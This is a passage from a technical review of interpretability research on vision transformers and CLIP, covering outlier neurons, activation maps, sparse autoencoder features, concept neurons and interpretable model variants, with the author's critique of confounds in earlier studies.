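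Of the follow-up papers, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) bears most directly on activation maps. In a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, they found that outliers appear right after the feed-forward layer of block 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer fire strongly at the outlier positions across images, and their activation maps match those positions almost perfectly. They are the same kind of neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues visualize. The main function of these few neurons is to mark the patches used for storage, but someone who saw only the maps might well conclude that they detect blank walls or sky.

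Jiang and colleagues confirmed this by copying each such neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and setting its activation to zero everywhere else. This moved the outlier to the chosen token, and they could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. When they moved the outliers to an extra blank token outside the image, the model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3 per cent. Setting the neurons to zero without providing another place for the outliers cut accuracy by about 20 per cent, so the model relies on this storage.

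### Whether the patch that fires is the cause

Even when a neuron detects something in the image, the patch where it fires may not contain what it detects. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested this on a CLIP ViT-L/14, using features from learned dictionaries instead of neurons. They traced a feature's activation at one token back through the network to the input patches that contributed to it. One feature, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the trace led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fired only when pills appeared together with a frowning face.

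To check the traces, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and restored patches of the original in order of estimated importance. Activation recovered faster when they ordered the patches by traced contribution than by where the feature fired. They then inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, mismatches between the firing patch and the cause were rare and involved only the CLS token. Mismatches peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, but the results suggest that activation maps are a good guide in early layers and usually an acceptable one later on. The features with misleading maps tend to be abstract, such as "three" or "knight in armour", and the 2022 paper's most striking claims about CLIP concern abstract neurons in deep layers.

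*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) separates local from global features without judging each one by hand. The method takes two crops of the same image, one shifted by a single patch across and down. The shared patches have identical pixels, but their position embeddings and a few of the surrounding patches differ. The method then compares a feature's activation maps on the shared patches using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other. If a feature responds to local content, its map should barely change. The distance is averaged over the five images that activate the feature most, and features with low scores are called local and those with high scores global.

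In CLIP's ViT-B/16, 17,329 of 24,576 dictionary features counted as local. The global features fired mainly on outlier tokens, where their average activation was 83.45, compared with 1.66 on ordinary tokens. Ro and colleagues then removed each group from the patch tokens and trained linear models on what was left. Removing the local features lowered the score for labelling each part of a scene from 25.87 to 11.65, while removing the global features raised it slightly, to 26.02. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the local group is more than twice as large. The same pattern appeared in DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2, another model trained on captions. Results for classifying whole images were less consistent. In a CLIP model with higher input resolution, removing either group improved accuracy.

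The CLIP features come from the final layer. If the pooling found in 2022 were universal, the maps in that layer would be uniform. A uniform map would also get a low score, because it doesn't change when the crop shifts, so "local" here means "stable". But a linear model can't outline objects using uniform features. The large drop in the segmentation score therefore shows that CLIP's final patch tokens still contain a good deal of local information.

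### Background, foreground and fine detail

Activation maps also led Ghiasi and colleagues to compare ViTs with CNNs. A neuron in layer 6 of ViT-B/16 responds to grass and snow together. In a photograph of a wolf, it fires only on the background patches. Images synthesized from ViTs also tended to have better backgrounds than those from CNNs. Neither observation shows that a ViT uses the background more than a CNN does when classifying an image, so Ghiasi and colleagues tested this separately.

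"What do Vision Transformers Learn?" uses ImageNet training images with bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the labelled object. It masks either the inside of the box, leaving the background, or the outside, leaving the foreground. It reports accuracy on the masked images as a share of each network's accuracy on the full images.

| Network | Full image, top-5 accuracy (%) | Foreground only (% of full) | Background only (% of full) |
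|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 99.57 | 96.18 | 33.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.22 | 95.64 | 31.59 |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.32 | 93.89 | 31.07 |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.44 | 93.91 | 28.10 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.85 | 90.74 | 19.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.00 | 89.69 | 18.69 |
| DenseNet121 | 96.55 | 89.58 | 17.53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.09 | 86.84 | 15.94 |

Every ViT did better than every CNN in both conditions. The gap for backgrounds is large, including in top-1 accuracy (16.98 per cent for ViT-B/16 and 9.25 per cent for ResNet-50). Network size doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, as ResNet-152 barely improved on ResNet-50.

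This may not reflect a special ability to use backgrounds. The ViTs also lost less accuracy when the background was missing, so they may cope better with missing information of any kind. A large black rectangle is an unusual input, and Ghiasi and colleagues cite earlier findings that ViTs resist many kinds of corruption. They also point out that the boxes are imperfect. A rectangle around a wolf includes some of the grass and snow at its feet, which helps a network that uses backgrounds well even in the foreground condition. The background condition reveals less about the object because the box usually covers all of it, though the shape of the blacked-out area might still give a hint.

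Two other confounds, which the paper doesn't discuss, seem more serious to me than the boxes. First, the test images come from the training set, which explains the full-image accuracies of 96 per cent or more. A network that had memorized which background goes with which label would score well on backgrounds without having learned anything general about them. Second, the two kinds of network probably had different training. The ViT-B models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k before fine-tuning, whereas the CNNs came from torchvision, a standard library whose usual weights are trained on the 1,000-class set alone. Training on many more categories and photographs could help any network learn more about backgrounds. A fair comparison would train both kinds of network on the same data and test them on unseen photographs.

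The evidence for the claim about texture comes from low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail and keeps the coarse layout of light and colour. As Ghiasi and colleagues filtered ImageNet test images more heavily, ResNets' accuracy fell steeply and ViTs' accuracy fell much less. This agrees with earlier evidence that CNNs rely heavily on texture. But filtering also blurs sharp outlines and leaves coarse textures in place, so it tests sensitivity to fine detail more than sensitivity to texture. The difference in pretraining could also have affected the results.

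### What comes from the architecture and what from training

Raghu and colleagues pretrained ViTs and ResNets on the same dataset, JFT-300M, and found that the ViTs still combined information from across the image much earlier. The lowest quarter of a ViT's layers produced representations similar to those from the lower half of a ResNet's. Because the training data were the same, this is good evidence that architecture contributes to the difference. The ViTs' final tokens also kept clearer information about location than the ResNets did, but much of that advantage disappeared when a ViT was trained to classify from averaged tokens. How the classifier uses the tokens during training therefore has a large effect on how local they remain.

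The amount of training data also affects whether the lowest layers learn to attend locally. When Raghu and colleagues trained their larger ViTs only on ImageNet, these layers did not, and accuracy was much lower. The smaller ViT-B/32 learned local attention even when trained only on ImageNet.

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues compared six ways of training a ViT-B/16. All six models developed attention heads that attend to a spot just beside, above or below the current patch. The researchers think a ViT has to learn such heads to check whether one thing lies beside another, which a convolution can do directly. The models differed far more in their late layers. Those trained on labels, on captions or by matching altered views of the same image ended with heads that all attend over long distances, while those trained to fill in hidden parts of an image kept a mixture of short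 and long distances to the end.

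## What the neurons respond to, from edges to CLIP's concepts

Ghiasi and colleagues synthesized images for the layers of a ViT-B/32 trained to classify photographs. The images for early layers show edges and simple textures, those for deeper layers show parts of objects, and those for the deepest layers show recognizable objects. CNNs follow the same order, but their architecture forces it because their early units receive input from only a small area of the image. A ViT has to learn this order.

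The 2022 evidence for this progression is a set of example images sorted by layer. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the progression with CLIP-Dissect, a method that labels units automatically. It records how strongly each unit responds to 113,305 photographs, and a CLIP model scores how well each photograph matches each of 20,000 common English words. CLIP-Dissect then labels each unit with the word that best fits the photographs that activate it most, with a penalty for words that fit photographs in general.

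Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the units of four ViTs with the same 12-block design: one trained on labelled images, one trained to fill in hidden parts of images, DINOv2 and CLIP. In all four, colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the later ones. The labels also became more varied with depth. In the first layer of the ViT trained on labelled images, 19 units got the label "green", whereas labels in late layers usually appeared only once or twice. A ResNet-50 showed the same progression, with more texture units in the middle layers. They suggest that a network may need several nonlinear layers to compute a complex concept, whatever its architecture.

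This is good support for the 2022 claim, though Dorszewski and colleagues studied different units. They labelled the 768 outputs of each feed-forward layer, not the 3,072 neurons inside it. They kept only labels that fitted better than the average for their layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 units per layer. Because each layer had its own cutoff, the number of labelled units is similar in every layer, and the study can't show whether deep layers are easier to understand than shallow ones.

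In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Jinyeong Kim, Junhyeok Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University traced the progression in individual classifications. They used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and estimated how much each feature contributed to those in the next layer. When a ViT-B/16 recognized a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in layers 0 to 5 responded to green. Detectors for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that fires only for Granny Smiths combined the colour and the shape. They also found line detectors feeding into curve detectors, as earlier researchers had found in the CNN InceptionV1. Some early features depended on the patch grid. For example, one detector for L-shaped corners fired only when the corner fell inside a single patch.

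### The concept neurons in CLIP

In CLIP's ViT, Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons that don't fit neatly on a scale from edges to objects. The synthesized image for one neuron in layer 5 has sharp internal boundaries, like several pictures pasted together. The two ImageNet photographs that activate it most are also composites, one of an airport and one of an iPod taken apart in stages. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the neuron helps match captions containing phrases such as "before and after" or "step-by-step".

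Another neuron seems to respond to a viewpoint, since its synthesized image and top photographs all show scenes from above. For a third neuron, the synthesized image shows a crowd of people, but the top photographs show many copies of other objects. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds more to repetition than to the particular object repeated. Anyone who saw only the synthesized image would probably have called it a crowd neuron.

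The best-known examples come from layer 10. The synthesized image for the "death neuron" resembles skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activate it most include zombies, skeletons and bloody weapons. The synthesized image for the "music neuron" shows a disco ball, while its photographs show boomboxes, speakers, a record player, recording equipment and a performer. A disco ball and a record player don't look alike, so visual resemblance is a poor explanation for why one neuron responds to both.

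Ghiasi and colleagues attribute these neurons to the captions, which contain prepositions and adjectives as well as nouns. Captions also cover far more subjects than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which may lead the model to group objects into broader categories. They report that classifiers lack several of these neurons.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) had already reported concept neurons in a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a CNN rather than a transformer. One neuron fired for both images of Spider-Man and the word "spider". Others responded to particular public figures or fictional characters. Goh and colleagues compared these neurons with neurons in the human brain that respond to the same subject in different forms.

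The CNN evidence is stronger in one respect, because a neuron that responds to both a costumed superhero and a written word can hardly be detecting a shared texture. Ghiasi and colleagues show only photographs for the death and music neurons, and they don't report trying the written words "death" or "music". They cite the 2021 article when they compare the unreadable 768-entry vectors to "multi-modal neurons", because each entry mixes many concepts. Goh and colleagues use the term for nearly the reverse, a neuron that responds to one concept in several forms.

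### Whether language is the cause

Ghiasi and colleagues chose the examples in the 2022 paper and give no count, so it is hard to tell how common concept neurons are. For the death and music neurons, they show seven of the ten most activating photographs without explaining why they left out the other three. They also don't describe how they searched the classifiers for equivalents. A few examples can establish that concept neurons exist in CLIP, but showing that classifiers lack them requires a systematic search.

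Dorszewski and colleagues put under 5 per cent of automatically labelled units in their "abstract" category in every layer of every model, including CLIP. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled units were for activities such as golf, fishing and cooking, a larger share than in the other models. They suggest this is because captions often mention what people are doing. The low share of abstract labels is weak evidence against concept neurons, because it depends on which word each unit is given. A music neuron could easily be labelled "violin", which they count as an object, and no single word in the list would describe a neuron that responds to before-and-after pictures.

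Even if CLIP has more concept neurons, captions may not be the reason. CLIP's training images came from the internet, while the comparison models learned from curated collections of labelled photographs. Web images probably include many more album covers, Halloween costumes and diagrams in stages. A clean test would train the same ViT twice on the same images, once with captions and once without. None of the studies discussed here does this, but some of their results bear on it:

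- DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels or captions, yet Dorszewski and colleagues found a peak in activity labels in its middle layers. A network can apparently develop units for activities without any language.
- They also fine-tuned three of the ViTs, including CLIP, on photographs of blood cells. Labels for colours and textures became more common, while those for objects and activities became rarer. The images and the task changed what the units responded to, with no captions involved.
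- Kim and colleagues sorted dictionary features by hand into categories, one of which was for consistent high-level concepts that are hard to put into a single word. The proportions in CLIP and DINOv2 followed patterns similar to those in the label-trained ViT.

These results make it likely that captions influence which concepts a network represents. They give much less support to the idea that a network needs captions to represent broad concepts. Zimmermann and colleagues found that later layers of CLIP models are easier to understand than early ones, but this doesn't settle the question either, because those models also differed from the other models in their training data.

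### What happens when someone changes the neurons

A neuron might respond to skulls and zombies without affecting CLIP's output. Testing whether it does have an effect requires changing the neuron's activation and measuring what happens to the output, which Ghiasi and colleagues did not do for their CLIP examples.

A neuron's "second-order effect" is the part of its influence that passes through later attention layers and from there straight to the output. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) removed these effects from a 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/32 and measured how well the model still classified ImageNet photographs. Only neurons in fairly late feed-forward layers mattered much by this route, and each had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images.

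They also found that a neuron's second-order effects are approximately rank 1, meaning that the neuron pushes the representations of different images in nearly the same direction, by different amounts. One would expect this if late neurons have specialized functions, and it makes the layer-10 examples more plausible. It doesn't show that each function corresponds to one concept, because several concepts can share a direction. The layer-5 neuron for composite pictures probably has little second-order effect, though it could still affect the output through later feed-forward layers.

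*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann et al., 2023) provides more direct evidence that such neurons can affect a model's output. It studied a transformer that was pretrained only on text and then given images as input. Some of its neurons responded to particular image content, and changing their activations could remove a concept from the caption the model wrote. A neuron can therefore link pictures with words even when the transformer never saw a picture during pretraining. Language was still central to that transformer's training, so the result doesn't help decide between the two explanations for CLIP.

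### Neurons or learned features

If networks store features in superposition, a neuron with a readable image may still respond to other things that its top images don't show. Kim and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features to see which are easier to understand. They trained an SAE on the token vectors of each layer they studied in a label-trained ViT-B/16, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model of similar size. They annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

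To compare neurons with features, the researchers mixed the two and drew 640 visualizations per layer. They rated each one as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing whether it showed a neuron or a feature. Because they might still recognize their own features, they also had 16 students with no expertise in the field rate the visualizations. Both groups found the features clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

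In a second test, Kim and colleagues examined how much of a decision a small set of units can explain. They selected the units that mattered most for an image's class and measured how much of the model's score for that class those units could reproduce alone, on a scale from 0 (an empty set) to 100 (the whole model). The results below are averages over sets of different sizes, using the best selection method.

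| Model | Neurons (%) | SAE features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT trained on labels | 61.4 | 94.1 |
| DINOv2 | 42.8 | 85.1 |
| CLIP | 32.4 | 82.3 |

CLIP has the widest gap, so its single neurons seem especially poor units for explaining decisions. But the study's "neurons" appear to be entries of the 768-entry token vector, from which Ghiasi and colleagues had also struggled to get readable images. The study therefore confirms that those entries are hard to interpret, but it doesn't show how the 3,072 feed-forward neurons would compare.

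Features were also useful for changing the model. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and Kim and colleagues found a graffiti feature that contributed to the ViT's "freight car" prediction. They removed one misleading feature of this kind for each of seven classes. The model's score for telling photographs of the real object from photographs that contained only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent.

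Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Concepts* that SAEs trained on similar data can produce entirely different dictionaries. They avoid training an SAE by working from CLIP's weights. For each attention head, they multiply the value matrix by the output matrix and apply a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the head passes on information most strongly. They then use CLIP's text encoder to describe each direction as a combination of a few phrases. The phrases for one direction in layer 23 of a CLIP ViT-L/14 described shades of red, and those for another in layer 22 described winter scenes.

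So attention carries readable concepts, at least in CLIP's late layers, even though Ghiasi and colleagues got only noisy images when they visualized single entries of queries, keys and values.

### Replacing and retraining parts of CLIP

A more demanding test of learned features is to put them into the running model. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced CLIP's feed-forward layers, the same layers whose neurons Ghiasi and colleagues visualized. Their cross-layer transcoder turns the input of each feed-forward layer into a sparse code, with a dictionary 16 times as wide as the token vector. If *z*ᵢ is the code at layer *i*, the transcoder predicts the output of layer *j* as

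*ŷ*ⱼ = Σᵢ≤ⱼ *z*ᵢ *W*ᵢ→ⱼ,

where *W*ᵢ→ⱼ is a learned matrix. Each output is therefore a sum of contributions from that layer and the ones before it, and one can read off how much each contributes.

Accuracy depends on which feed-forward outputs are replaced. On 100 ImageNet classes, the original CLIP ViT-B/32 had an accuracy of 80.42 per cent. Replacing the outputs only for the CLS token, in all 12 layers, gave 80.86 per cent. Replacing them for every token gave 80.44 per cent when limited to the last five layers, but only 68.90 per cent across all layers, because errors in the patch tokens build up. The loss was much smaller in ViT-B/16, where accuracy fell from 84.34 to 83.12 per cent with the best version.

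The contributions are also evidence about when the CLS token collects its information. Each layer's output for patch tokens came mostly from that layer's own code, while the last layer's output for the CLS token drew on codes from many earlier layers. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 view that the CLS token gathers global information mainly at the end. However, the transcoder models only the feed-forward layers, not attention, which brings the information in. Chatzoudis and colleagues so far describe which layers matter, and leave finding concepts in these codes to future work.

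In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead trained a CLIP model to be interpretable from the start. They made its final image and text vectors 72 times as wide, with 55,296 entries, and set negative values to zero. After training on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, fewer than 1 per cent of the entries were active for a typical input. Most entries responded to both images and text, so the researchers could name them by finding the words that activated them most. One "British" entry responded to pictures of currency, buildings and food, and to the names of cities. These entries resemble the neurons of Goh and colleagues more closely than the 2022 examples do, because there is evidence that they respond to both pictures and words.

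Sparse CLIP averaged 75.6 per cent accuracy on six classification benchmarks, slightly above the 75.1 per cent of an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. It did worse at matching photographs with detailed captions, ranking the right photograph first for 43.7 per cent of captions, against 45.5 per cent for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suspect that it represents the main subject at the expense of the rest of the scene. The wider layer gives the image encoder 14 per cent more parameters, and they can't rule out that these explain the gains in accuracy. They caution that their findings about Sparse CLIP don't transfer directly to existing CLIP models.

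The 2022 paper credited the width of the feed-forward layer for its readable neurons. In smaller trial runs, Qin and colleagues varied the width of CLIP's final vector and the nonlinearity separately. Without the nonlinearity, every entry stayed active at any width, but with it, widening the vector made the code sparser and the model more accurate. This suggests that width alone would not have made the neurons readable, although the researchers measured sparsity and accuracy in the final vector, not the readability of inner neurons.

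This later work makes almost no use of synthesized images. Qin and colleagues interpret entries through words and real images, and Dorszewski and colleagues through photographs and automatic labels. Kim and colleagues considered the 2022 method but chose real images, citing evidence that people understand them better. They made artificial images only to check their curve detectors, drawing curves at controlled angles and measuring how strongly each detector fired. Each detector responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range. Such drawings isolate what makes a feature fire, as feature visualization is supposed to do, but researchers need a good guess about the feature before they can draw them.
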